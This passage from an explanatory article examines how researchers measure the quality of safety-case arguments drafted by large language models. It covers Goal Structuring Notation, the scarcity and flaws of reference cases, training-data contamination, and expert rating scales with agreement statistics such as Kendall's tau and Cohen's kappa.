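# Measuring the quality of machine-generated assurance arguments

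## What an assurance argument is and what there is to measure

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a property it needs, such as safety, security or reliability. A case about safety is called a safety case. The organisation that builds the system usually writes the case, and a regulator or certification body reads it before deciding whether to approve the system for use. Makers of certain medical devices must submit an assurance case to the US Food and Drug Administration, and engineers also write them for aircraft, railways, cars and nuclear plants. In air traffic control, a single safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*).

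The assurance argument is the reasoning in the case that links the evidence to the main conclusion. Writing one by hand can take months, so since 2023 researchers have tried having large language models (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) draft them. A model can produce a fluent draft almost at once, but it is harder to tell whether the draft is good, partly because "good" can mean several things.

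### The parts of an argument

Engineers most often draw assurance arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, maintains the rules in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). A GSN diagram consists of boxes of different shapes, joined by arrows. There are six main kinds of box:

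- A goal states a claim, something that is either true or false. The goal at the top of the diagram is the conclusion of the whole case.
- A strategy describes the reasoning that leads from lower claims to the claim above them. It should make no claim of its own.
- A solution refers to an item of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context box gives information that readers need in order to interpret a claim or strategy, such as the definition of a term.
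- An assumption is a statement that the author has deliberately left without support.
- A justification explains why the author chose a particular claim or line of reasoning.

Two kinds of arrow join them. SupportedBy runs from a claim down to the strategy, further claims or evidence that support it. InContextOf attaches a context box, assumption or justification to a claim or strategy.

If a diagram shows two goals beneath a third, its author is asserting that the lower two, if true, are enough to establish the upper one. Drawing the arrows doesn't make that assertion correct. SCSC says explicitly that the notation documents an argument and that readers must decide for themselves how far to believe it.

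### An example: the X-ray machine

One of the first attempts to have a language model write safety cases came from Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*. They compared the output of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with two reference cases, meaning cases that people had written. The smaller of the two concerns an X-ray backscatter machine of the sort that airports have used to scan passengers. It has nine elements. In structured prose, the indented text version of a GSN diagram that language models usually read and write, it looks like this:

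```
G1 (goal): All causes of overradiation have been eliminated
    C1 (context): Identified all causes of overradiation
    S1 (strategy): Argument over all identified causes
        G2 (goal): Software operating as intended
            Sn1 (solution): Formal verification results
            Sn2 (solution): Testing results
        G3 (goal): Timer interlock operating correctly
            Sn3 (solution): Fault tree analysis
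            Sn4 (solution): Testing results
```

Overradiation means radiation above the permitted amount. At the bottom of the argument, two items of evidence support the claim that the software works as intended: the results of formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and the results of tests. A fault tree analysis and another set of test results support the claim about the timer interlock, a safety device that stops the exposure when its time is up. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could produce it.

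S1 is then meant to connect these two claims to the top claim by going through the causes of overradiation one by one and showing that each is gone. But the case never lists the causes. Readers have to infer that the engineers found two, misbehaving software and a failed interlock, and that G2 and G3 each rule out one. They also have to assume that the software's intended behavior was safe, because a program can meet its specification and still deliver too high a dose if the specification allows it.

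The argument depends most on C1. G2 and G3 can show at most that the engineers have eliminated every cause they identified, whereas G1 covers all causes. G1 therefore follows from G2 and G3 only if the engineers identified every cause, which is what C1 states. Nothing in the case supports C1. If the engineers overlooked one cause, such as a technician's error in calibrating the beam, the top claim would be false even if all four items of evidence were flawless.

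The case comes from *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution* by Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016), who kept it very small for illustration. They call C1 "our assumption" in the text but draw it as context in the diagram. SCSC lists this among the common errors in GSN, and its own introductory example puts an almost identical statement, that all credible hazards have been identified, in an assumption box. Relabelling C1 as an assumption would at least warn the reader that nobody has supported it. To support it, the author would have to turn it into a goal and supply evidence, such as a record of how the team searched for causes and who took part.

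Duan and colleagues use the example to illustrate a way of scoring confidence that leaves out C1. A reviewer lists doubts about each item of evidence, counts how many have been resolved, and adds up the counts. In their sample figures, reviewers have resolved 5 of 6 doubts about Sn1, 6 of 7 about Sn2, 2 of 8 about Sn3 and 3 of 9 about Sn4, which gives G1, the top claim, a score of 16 out of 30. Because C1 isn't counted, G1 would get the same score even if nobody had looked for causes.

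### Four steps of review

Human reviewers already have a four-step procedure for finding such weaknesses. SCSC sets it out, and Yu and colleagues trace it to a 2007 paper by the safety researcher Tim Kelly. The steps get harder as they go, and the earlier ones need to come first because there is little point in judging the strength of an argument that nobody can follow.

Argument comprehension means finding the claims, strategies, assumptions and evidence. In an ordinary prose report, this can be so laborious that the standard likens it to "industrial archaeology". GSN removes most of the labour because every box shows its type. The reader still has to check that each box contains what its type requires, for example that a strategy describes reasoning and does not contain a claim.

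Well-formedness checks examine the whole structure for circular arguments, claims with nothing beneath them, evidence with no clear role and disconnected fragments. This takes a reviewer more work than reading the boxes one at a time, but it requires no knowledge of X-ray machines, and software can do some of it. For a computer, these checks may well be easier than those on individual boxes, since finding a loop in a diagram is much simpler than telling a claim from a description of reasoning. The X-ray case does well here. Eight links join its nine elements without forming a loop, and both lines of argument end in evidence.

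Expressive sufficiency means that the author has written enough for a reader to understand the argument fully. It is harder to assess because the reviewer must notice what is missing. No structural rule requires the X-ray case to list the identified causes, but without the list nobody can check whether S1 does what it describes.

In the last step, argument criticism and defeat, the reviewer asks whether the premises together support the conclusion strongly enough. Assurance arguments are generally inductive, meaning their evidence makes the conclusion probable but not certain, so a reviewer cannot complete this step just by checking rules. SCSC lists six attributes to consider: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. C1 has a coverage problem. Dependency would be a problem if both sets of test results came from one rig with a faulty dose meter, and relevance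 would be a problem if the tests had run on an earlier version of the software. To raise any of these objections, a reviewer needs knowledge of X-ray machines, and of this machine in particular, that the case does not contain.

Even then, nobody has opened the test reports, so SCSC adds an audit of the evidence, in which the reviewer confirms that the cited items exist and support the claims. In the X-ray case, "Testing results" is only a label, and a reader can't tell from it whether the machine passed its tests.

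### Four properties that a measure may capture

The steps of review suggest that evaluation is difficult because the easiest checks to run are the least relevant to the question a regulator cares about. A score for a machine-generated argument may reflect any of four properties, and an argument can have one without the others.

An argument has correct form if it follows the rules of its notation. Correct form matters because a malformed argument wastes the reviewer's time, but a well-formed argument can still be nonsense. For example, the X-ray case would still have correct form if it cited "Photographs of the sky" instead of "Formal verification results".

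A generated argument can also be measured by its resemblance to a case that people have written. A model that reproduced the nine elements word for word would get the highest possible score, but C1 would be as unsupported as before. Another model might argue from radiation shielding and an independent dose monitor and score lower, though its argument could well be stronger. High resemblance therefore indicates a good argument only if the reference case is itself sound. If there are many other sound ways to argue the point, low resemblance doesn't indicate a bad one.

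Persuasiveness is an argument's effect on its reader. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, quoted by Duan and colleagues, requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and rightly treats compelling and valid as separate requirements. In the slides for his talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Robin Bloomfield (2025), a specialist in assurance cases, asked himself why he had preferred the "worse" safety report. He also listed "articulate and persuasive, beguiling" among the ways in which AI differs from earlier automation. Language models are good at producing text that sounds competent, so when a generated argument convinces its readers, that is weaker evidence of quality than it would be for an engineer's argument. This also affects expert ratings, because an expert who means to judge the reasoning may be responding partly to the prose.

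An assurance argument is sound if its evidence is true and relevant and does support the top claim, which is what the regulator needs. Rushby (2022), in *Confidence Measures for Assurance Cases in CLARISSA*, makes logical soundness the primary positive measure of confidence and tests whether the weight of each body of evidence crosses some threshold in support of its claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess confidence in three further ways: probabilistic assessment, dialectical examination (a deliberate search for objections) and the risks that remain. Setting a threshold or weighing a remaining risk takes judgement about the actual system, which comparing texts cannot supply.

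All four are properties of a document, and Bloomfield would add the engineers' understanding of the system. Safety engineers struggle with assurance cases partly because they are struggling to understand the system, and he argues that good cases come from this kind of struggle. A team could in principle receive a sound argument from a machine and understand its own product no better than before.

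### What the early studies measured

Graydon and Lehman (2025), of NASA's Langley Research Center, survey the early research in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They wanted to know whether any science supported the enthusiasm for AI in certification. They found 14 works: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of them, six proposed generating defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them), and four proposed translating parts of arguments into formal logic. Some proposed more than one use. Only eight of the 14 described any study of whether the idea worked.

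Graydon and Lehman sort those studies into three overlapping kinds. Four works used knowledge checks, in which researchers quiz a model about the notation. Sivakumar and colleagues put 19 questions to GPT-4, 13 about the rules of GSN and six asking for small samples of it. Two graduate students graded the answers from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (inaccurate). The average over four rounds was 1.44, which Sivakumar and colleagues equated with a university grade of A, even though GPT-4 wrongly described assumptions and justifications as text in brackets rather than ovals. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers to such questions are in manuals publicly available online. A good mark shows that a model can recite or apply the rules of form, but it is not evidence that the arguments the model writes are sound.

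Six works used replication checks, which test whether a model can reproduce an argument or a list of defeaters that people wrote earlier. These checks measure resemblance, and Graydon and Lehman doubt that they show any general ability. The remaining kind of study compares models or prompting methods to find out which performs best. These comparisons generally also score the output against a human-made baseline, so they rank by resemblance and have the same limits. Some researchers also asked experts whether the generated elements were reasonable, which measures more than resemblance but introduces the problem of persuasion.

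The survey concluded in May 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated efficacy. Newer work has widened the range of both measures and models. In November 2025 Yu and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, review assurance cases instead of writing them. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) analyzes how the elements connect instead of comparing wording, and also addresses the problem of telling human-written cases from generated ones. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (August 2026) moves from textbook examples to an industrial one, compliance with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act.

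## Reference cases: how few there are and what they can show

Most tests of machine-generated arguments compare them with reference cases, so the results depend on which ones researchers can get. Researchers mostly work with small examples from academic papers, plus two larger cases that they have used for a different purpose. Ideally, they would have a few hundred complete cases that regulators had accepted, along with the engineering documents behind each one.

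### Why complete cases are rarely public

Industrial assurance cases are typically proprietary and covered by non-disclosure agreements, according to Millet, Diemert and colleagues in *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*. A good case records how a system could fail and which doubts its engineers could not remove, so a carmaker that published one would have to consider how competitors, attackers and lawyers might use it. Millet and colleagues wrote a case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, and posted it on CERN's website. Ten of the doubts in it expose unmitigated risks, and CERN's experts confirmed that all ten are valid.

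Some organisations do publish their safety cases. Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, released one for a system in which aircraft broadcast information to help controllers manage traffic at airports. But that case is preliminary and partial, so it is a poor test of whether a model can write a whole one.

The other obstacle is size. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, notes that a case can contain thousands of connected elements. Even a willing owner would find it hard to release a case as long as the air traffic control example, because somebody has to check the case and its hundreds of supporting documents for confidential material. Releasing only the argument is easier, but then outsiders can't look at the evidence.

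Researchers can write their own cases, but this is slow. The collider case, which has 509 elements and which Millet and colleagues call medium-sized, took four safety engineers about three months, with a combined effort of 92 days. Sivakumar (2024) reviewed the safety assurance literature for a thesis, found important areas with no full safety case, and built one by hand for a machine-learning component of an autonomous vehicle.

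### What researchers use instead

In the 2023 experiments with GPT-4, Sivakumar and colleagues paired the X-ray machine with a tire-noise recogniser, a car component that uses microphones and machine learning to detect from the sound of the wheels whether the road is dry. The chassis and engine-power controls adjust to its output, so reporting a wet road as dry could be dangerous.

Odu (2024) released the files for *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, a study that uses partial assurance cases for five more systems: ACAS Xu, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions; BlueROV2, an underwater robot; an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients; a messaging server; and DeepMind's system for analyzing retinal scans.

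Agrawal, Khoshmanesh and colleagues (2019) provide a larger set in *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases*. They wanted to find which parts of a safety case a system change affects. Their drone data consist of safety trees, each an argument that the drone meets a single requirement. The trees aren't in GSN, and none is a safety case for the whole drone.

The two largest cases are the collider case and one about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Both appear in research on defeaters, and *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) gives their sizes.

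| Human-written material | Cases | Elements per case | Use in research on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine | 1 | 9 | Generating whole cases |
| Tire-noise recogniser | 1 | 14 | Generating whole cases |
| Five systems in Odu | 5 | 24 on average | Generating cases from patterns |
| Drone trees from Agrawal and colleagues | 39 | 28 on average | Predicting links between elements |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | 317 | Generating defeaters |
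| Large Hadron Collider protection | 1 | 506 or 509 | Generating defeaters |

Millet and colleagues counted 509 elements in the collider case and Rohlinger and colleagues give 506, but the difference is trivial. More importantly, the small and large cases serve different tasks. With the small cases, researchers ask a model to write an argument. With the large ones, they give the model an argument that people have already written and ask it for objections, so good results there are weak evidence that it could have written the argument itself.

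In 2026 Fariz Ikhwantri and Dusica Marijan of Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo gathered the first four rows of the table into one public dataset for *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*. They added 217 machine-generated cases from the earlier studies, for a total of 263. The 39 drone trees have no generated counterparts, so human and generated cases can be compared only in the GSN part, which has seven human cases and 217 generated ones.

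The 217 generated cases also cover only seven systems. Sivakumar and colleagues produced 32 of them by running four versions of a prompt four times on each of two systems, and the other 185 come from Odu's study of five systems. Because the cases include many attempts at the same system, a researcher can learn a good deal from them about how GPT-4 and its successor varied from run to run, but much less about how well they would do on a new one.

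The set of human-written cases is also small in absolute terms. The seven cases contain 144 elements in total, fewer than a third as many as the collider case alone. The collider team produced about five and a half elements per day of effort, and at that pace one engineer could write all 144 in 26 days.

Ikhwantri and Marijan attribute all the generated cases in the dataset to GPT-4o, although Sivakumar and colleagues used the older GPT-4. The source files also contained only the text of each generated element, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o infer the arrows between elements afterwards. This complicates any comparison with the arrows that people drew.

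New studies tend to reuse the same cases. In 2026, Rohlinger and colleagues trained their classifiers on judgements of defeaters for the cruise control and collider cases, both of which Viger's team had already used. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but a quirk in one case can affect several studies, which may then appear to confirm each other.

### Flaws in the references

Many papers call the reference case the ground truth, which suggests that someone has established that it is correct. This can be misleading. The X-ray case, for example, contains an unsupported claim that every cause of overradiation has been identified.

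The tire-noise case has different problems. The text in its strategy box is a claim that someone has systematically analyzed the algorithm's strengths and weaknesses, and claims don't belong in a strategy. The assumption box contains only the words "Assumptions in safety concept", so readers never learn what the assumptions are. Two of the seven items of evidence, "Maximum distance threshold" and "Out of distribution detection" (noticing inputs unlike those in the training data), appear to be features of the design. A reviewer would want a report showing that they work. Sivakumar and colleagues adapted the case from a 2021 paper by Simon Burton and colleagues, so the original argument may well be better than this short version.

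Other references have clerical faults. Some use one identifier for two elements, which makes it unclear which element a link points to. Some leave branches undeveloped, so a claim has no argument beneath it yet. Researchers have filled in missing parts themselves. They also asked the developers of the cases for help but mostly did not get it.

The dataset that Ikhwantri and Marijan compiled allows a simple check on Odu's five cases. Joining n elements into one connected diagram takes at least n − 1 links, so the five cases, which have 121 elements in total, need at least 116 links. They have 112. At least one case must therefore contain disconnected fragments, which means it isn't well-formed. The links may have been missing from the original diagrams or lost when the diagrams were converted into data.

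Because of such flaws, a model can lose marks for doing better than the reference. If the reference leaves a claim about sensor failure undeveloped and the model supplies a sensible argument for it, every element of that argument counts as a departure from the reference. The same happens if the model replaces "Out of distribution detection" with a test report on the detector. The scores would be more informative if someone repaired the references first, but that person would then be both deciding the correct answer and scoring models against it.

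The collider case is more reliable because Millet and colleagues had CERN's experts check it. But it too is a reconstruction, built from technical documents about a machine that was already running and written as an example for researchers and industry. It shows what a detailed argument looks like, but it can't show what a regulator would accept.

### Whether the model has already seen the answer

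Graydon and Lehman object that a model may pass a replication check by repeating its training data. The reference cases they examined came from papers that were public before the models' training cutoffs. The X-ray case, for example, appeared in 2016, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so GPT-4 may have been trained on it.

The results for the X-ray case suggest that GPT-4 wasn't reciting it. In half of their runs, Sivakumar and colleagues gave the model only enough information about the machine to identify the case. If it had memorised the case, it should have done very well even then. But raters scored the X-ray attempts at 3.38 on average, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and scores were no better than 3.5 in the runs without background.

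This doesn't rule out a weaker influence. GPT-4 could have learned to argue over all identified causes from this paper or from dozens like it. That is legitimate to some extent, since engineers also learn from published examples. It becomes a problem when researchers treat the result as evidence about new systems, which have no published argument to learn from.

The prompt can also leak the answer. When Sivakumar and colleagues provided background, they took it only from the papers that contain the reference cases. They list this as a limitation because the papers may omit important facts about the systems, but it could also make the task too easy. Each paper describes its system in order to present a particular argument, so it presumably describes the features that the argument needs. An engineer starting a real case has to decide what matters in hazard analyses, design documents and test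 records, most of which were written without the finished argument in mind. That selection is a large part of the job, and much of it was already done in the background taken from the papers.

Even in the runs without background, the prompt for the tire-noise case stated the danger that the system might wrongly identify a road as dry, so the model did not have to find it. For a real system, finding the dangers comes before writing the argument and is often harder.

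Odu's study partly guards against memorisation by rewriting assurance case patterns, which are reusable templates with blanks, in a new format made of predicates. A predicate here is a short formal statement, for example that an element is a goal or that it supports another element. Because the format is new, a model can't have been trained on the patterns in that form, and it has to interpret them to fill in the blanks.

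The model may still have seen the answer, even if the question is new to it. The finished cases for ACAS Xu and BlueROV2 are published, and naming the system in the prompt could be enough for a model to recall parts of them. A stronger test would change facts about the system, such as replacing one sensor with another, and check whether the argument changed to match. A model working from memory would probably keep arguing about the old sensor.

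Writing a new case, as Sivakumar did for the vehicle component, gives better protection because no existing model can have been trained on it, but only until someone publishes the case. Odu's files have been public since September 2024 and the collider case since early 2023, so newer models may have been trained on both. This makes it harder to update the old experiments. If a 2026 model's output is closer to the X-ray case than GPT-4's was, the model may be better at constructing arguments, or its training data may have included the many papers that discuss the case, including those that reproduce it in full. Researchers who want to measure progress need some cases that they never release.

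### What small cases leave out

Graydon and Lehman also object that the references are small academic examples, and that real safety assurance requires much work that such examples leave out. They point to the standards for civil aircraft: ARP4754B for developing systems, ARP4761A for assessing their safety, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. An argument about an aircraft has to draw on the work these standards require, whereas the X-ray case reduces the equivalent work to four labels.

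The collider case gives some idea of what is missing. Its top claim is that the protection system prevents damage when particles stray from the beam. The argument has four branches, one for each subsystem. One branch includes the claim that the Beam Interlock System, which decides when to stop, will pass on the loss of its permission signal in less than 100 microseconds. Beneath that claim, the engineers list what could block or delay the message and answer each possibility. One item of evidence explains that if the transmission lines are damaged, the signal disappears, which itself triggers a request to dump the beam. It links to the design document that describes this.

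A model could write the X-ray case's claim "Software operating as intended" about almost any machine without knowing anything about it. By contrast, to write the claim about the interlock, it would have to find the time limit in CERN's documentation and understand how it fits into the 400 microseconds that the whole system has to dump the beam. Millet and colleagues observe that public examples often rely on generic claims, and the one they quote, "All hazards have been identified", is nearly the same as the weakest part of the X-ray case. A model can match a generic reference with equally generic claims.

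Larger cases are also harder to keep consistent. An author can see all of a nine-element argument at once, but in one with 500 elements, terms have to keep the same meaning across distant branches, and a change in one place may require changes in several others. Millet and colleagues ran into both problems and wished their software had helped more. A model that handles the X-ray case well might still use terms inconsistently or miss necessary changes in a longer argument, and no test on the X-ray case would reveal this.

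Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are modest in size and say they plan to try larger ones. Odu's cases are larger, averaging 24 elements, but that is still only about a twentieth of the size of the collider case. The August 2026 work on the Cyber Resilience Act uses more realistic material. The objection still applies to the small academic cases, though. They can show that a model can write a short argument in the right style, but not whether it could write one that a certification body would read.

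### Several good arguments, one reference

There is more than one good way to argue that a system is safe, and this would remain a problem even with a larger and cleaner set of references. Viger mentions that an author can divide the top claim by hazard, by subsystem or by environmental condition. The collider case divides it by subsystem. Another team might have gone through the ways a beam can become unstable and shown how the machine handles each one. Both teams could cite the same design documents and reach the same conclusion, yet share hardly any intermediate claims. If one argument were the reference, the other would score badly.

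Graydon and Lehman raise a similar problem with defeaters. Some researchers reported that a model hadn't produced the "right number" of them, and Graydon and Lehman ask what the right number is. The same question could be asked of subclaims, since nothing about an X-ray machine requires its safety argument to have exactly two.

Sivakumar and colleagues anticipated the objection and asked raters to score reasonability as well as similarity. An element is reasonable if it is absent from the reference case but could fairly belong there. In one run on the X-ray machine, for example, GPT-4 added a goal about compliance with safety standards and regulations, supported by certification documents, training records and operation manuals. The reference case contains none of this, but Sivakumar and colleagues regard it as a valid addition.

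This is fairer than counting an unexpected element as an error. However, an element can be reasonable in a safety case without supporting this one's top-level claim. A training record shows that someone attended a course, and a certificate shows that an inspector was satisfied, but neither establishes that any particular cause of overradiation is gone. Whether the added element strengthens the argument depends on how it connects to the rest, and a plausibility rating may not capture that.

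A more direct remedy would be to have several teams independently write a case for the same system, then measure how much their cases differ. If two competent teams typically agreed on only a third of their claims, a generated case that agreed with one of them on a third would look normal rather than like a failure, as it does now. The GSN part of the 2026 dataset has only one human case for each system, so nobody can calculate this baseline from it. Collecting second versions need not take much work, at least for systems this small. At the collider team's pace, one engineer would need a little over five working weeks to write new versions of all seven cases, plus time to learn about the systems.

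## Expert ratings and how far raters agree

Since 2023, researchers have asked small groups of raters to score each generated case from 1 to 5. The scores have plain labels such as "mostly reasonable", but a score's meaning depends on who gave it, what the raters were shown, and whether other raters would have agreed.

### The two scales

In the 2023 experiments with GPT-4, Sivakumar and colleagues used two five-point scales. On both, 1 is the best score.

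| Score | Similarity to the reference case | Reasonability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Totally correct | Totally reasonable |
| 2 | Mostly correct | Mostly reasonable |
| 3 | Moderately correct | Moderately reasonable |
| 4 | Slightly correct | Slightly reasonable |
| 5 | Incorrect | Unreasonable |

The similarity labels are confusing because they call resemblance correctness, so a good argument that differs from the reference can come out as "incorrect".

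Reasonability is harder to apply. Its definition, from a 2023 study of GPT-4 and goal models by Chen and colleagues, concerns single elements that the reference lacks. But raters gave one score to a whole case, and Sivakumar and colleagues don't explain how to combine judgments of single elements into that score. If a model adds nine sensible elements and one absurd one, a rater might average them and give a 2, or decide that the absurd one spoils the case and give a 4. Read strictly, the definition can't be used to score a perfect copy of the reference, since a copy adds nothing.

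GPT-4 wrote the cases as structured prose, and the team converted each one into a GSN diagram for the raters to score. The diagrams make the cases easier to compare, but whoever draws them may have to decide what an unclear line of text was meant to support, which can make an argument look clearer to the raters than it was in the original text.

### What the raters found

GPT-4 generated 32 cases, 16 for each system, using four versions of the prompt. The versions differed in whether they included background on the system and whether they included the rules of GSN.

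| Average score | Neither | Background only | GSN rules only | Both | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tire noise, similarity | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| X-ray, similarity | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.38 |
| Tire noise, reasonability | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| X-ray, reasonability | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.31 |

Raters found the X-ray cases less similar to their reference than the tire-noise cases but more reasonable, so the two scales seem to measure different things. For the tire-noise cases, giving the model background information improved similarity from about 3.4 to about 2.6 (lower is better) but did not improve reasonability. The background came from the paper that contains the reference case, so it may have mainly steered the model towards that case.

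Smaller differences in the table mean little because each average covers four cases, so a one-point change in one case can erase a gap of 0.25. Sivakumar and colleagues round the overall reasonability scores to whole numbers, which makes the tire-noise cases "moderately reasonable" and the X-ray cases "mostly reasonable". The scores behind these two verdicts differ by a total of six points across 16 cases.

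Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeats these reasonability scores and adds a third system, which manages a car's position in its lane. The four averages for this system are 2.7, 2.4, 2.8 and 1.9. The thesis gives their mean as 2, but it is 2.45. Sivakumar also replaces the human similarity rating with measures computed from the text.

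Odu and colleagues used the reasonability scale in 2024 on 40 cases written by two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Each model made five attempts at each of four systems, while the fifth system, DeepMind's retinal scanner software, served as the worked example in the prompt. The 40 cases came from the best of nine prompt designs, so the scores describe the models at their strongest. The models were also filling in patterns, which means that people had written part of what the raters were judging. These are the average scores, sorted by the first rater's:

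| Model and system | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aircraft collision avoidance | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, messaging server | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, underwater robot | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, underwater robot | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, infusion pump | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o, infusion pump | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, messaging server | 3.8 | 3.4 |

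GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo, averaging 2.75 against 3.05 (lower is better). Three quarters of that lead comes from the messaging server, and the gap on the other three systems is only 0.1. Scores varied much more between systems than between models. Averaged over both models and both raters, the collision avoidance cases scored 2.15 and the infusion pump cases 3.4.

GPT-4o's cases were rated less reasonable in 2024 than GPT-4's were in 2023, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o wrote worse cases. The systems, prompts and raters all differed, and a 3 in one study may not mean the same as a 3 in the other. The same problem will affect any newer model that researchers test with a new panel. To measure progress since GPT-4o, researchers would have to give the same raters a mixture of old and new cases.

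### Who the raters were

Sivakumar and colleagues used two graduate students and a faculty member as raters. Odu's two raters co-wrote the paper and had strong experience in system assurance and GSN. Neither paper mentions a rater who designs X-ray machines or infusion pumps. The panels were therefore expert in assurance arguments in general, which helps raters follow an argument and check for the usual parts, but is less help in noticing that the argument omits a way a particular pump can fail.

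Authors who rate their own method's output have an interest in the result, which can bias even honest raters. Someone who has spent months on a prompt knows what the model was meant to produce, and may read a vague claim as the sensible one it resembles. Odu's raters were fairly severe, and concluded that human developers are still needed. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a favourable score from the people who built the method.

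Neither paper describes blinding, or hiding the source of each case from raters. Raters who know that a model wrote the cases may look harder for mistakes, or may be impressed that it could write them at all. Raters in both studies scored only generated cases, so there is no human score for comparison. A score of 2.31 would be close to the human level if engineers' own arguments typically scored 2.2, and the X-ray reference case, which makes an unsupported claim about identified causes, might not have received a 1 itself.

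Sivakumar and colleagues also held meetings to resolve conflicts between raters, and they publish no separate scores for each rater. Their averages suggest that only the agreed scores went into the results. Each average covers four runs, and 15 of the 16 are multiples of 0.25, as they would be if every case had one whole-number score. The exception, 2.8, is probably 2.75 rounded. Averaging three separate ratings per case would mostly have produced other decimals, such as 2.58 or 2.67. Readers therefore can't tell whether a 3 came from three raters who all gave a 3 or from a compromise between a 1 and a 5. Because the raters were two students and a faculty member, the compromise may also have leaned towards the faculty member's score.

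Meetings of this kind are good practice in an actual review. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that all 19 practitioners named review as a source of confidence. One said the best way to gain confidence was "a big open discussion between several reviewers and the authors". A discussion can bring out a flaw that only one person noticed. But to measure agreement, researchers have to record the scores before the discussion starts.

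Two studies outside assurance show how to collect independent ratings before combining them. For *RubRIX* (2026), a study of AI replies to caregivers, three of its authors checked an automated evaluator's verdicts on 150 replies without knowing which model had written each reply. They accepted 137 verdicts when working alone and 133 after reviewing all 150 together. Because the paper reports both counts, readers can see that the change was small. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of refining scientific hypotheses, two raters worked without seeing each other's labels. A fixed rule replaced discussion, and an error counted only if both raters had flagged it.

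### Kendall's tau

Odu's team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order the same items. It takes every possible pair of cases and asks whether both raters prefer the same one. If they do, the pair is concordant. If they prefer different ones, it is discordant. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, the formula that Sivakumar and colleagues give is:

```
tau = (C − D) / (C + D)
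```

The result is 1 if the raters never order a pair differently and −1 if they always do. A value near 0 means one rater's order doesn't help predict the other's.

Suppose rater A gives three cases the scores 1, 2 and 3, while rater B gives them 2, 3 and 4. All three pairs of cases are concordant, so tau is 1, its maximum. Tau depends only on how each rater orders the cases, so it doesn't reflect that B scored every case one point higher than A.

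Something close to this happened in Odu's study. In the table above, the second rater's averages never fall as the first rater's rise. Of the 28 pairs of rows, 24 are concordant and four contain a tie, so tau for these averages is 1. Over the 40 individual cases, tau was 0.69, which by the formula means the raters agreed on the order of about 85% of the pairs in which both had a preference. But the first rater's overall average was 0.45 points higher than the second's, at 3.13 compared with 2.68.

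That difference is larger than the 0.30 points between the two models. If the first rater had scored only GPT-4o and the second only GPT-4 Turbo, the averages would have been 3.0 and 2.85, and GPT-4 Turbo would have come out ahead. The ranking holds because both raters scored everything and both preferred GPT-4o overall. The verbal rating is less certain, since the stricter rater's average for GPT-4o is exactly "moderately reasonable" and the other's is halfway to "mostly".

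Odu's team concludes from tau that the raters gave "consistent, reliable and similar ratings". Tau measures agreement on order, so it supports "consistent" in that sense, but it can't show that the ratings were similar. Agreement on order is enough for choosing the better of two models, but deciding whether a draft is good enough to give to an engineer requires agreement on the scores themselves.

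Ties are another complication because they are common when 40 cases share five possible scores. The formula ignores tied pairs, while other versions of tau adjust for them. Odu's figure came from an online calculator, and the paper doesn't specify how the calculator handled ties, so the 85% is approximate.

Sivakumar and colleagues also report a tau, but only for the two students' grades on the GSN quiz. It averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the four rounds. They report no agreement figure for the 32 safety cases, which are much harder to judge than quiz answers.

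### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa counts how often two raters give exactly the same score, then corrects for the matches that would occur by luck. If p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e the share expected by chance, then:

```
kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Raters A and B had a perfect tau but never gave the same score, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0. Each rater gave a third of the items a 2 and another third a 3, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 2/9 and kappa is −0.29.

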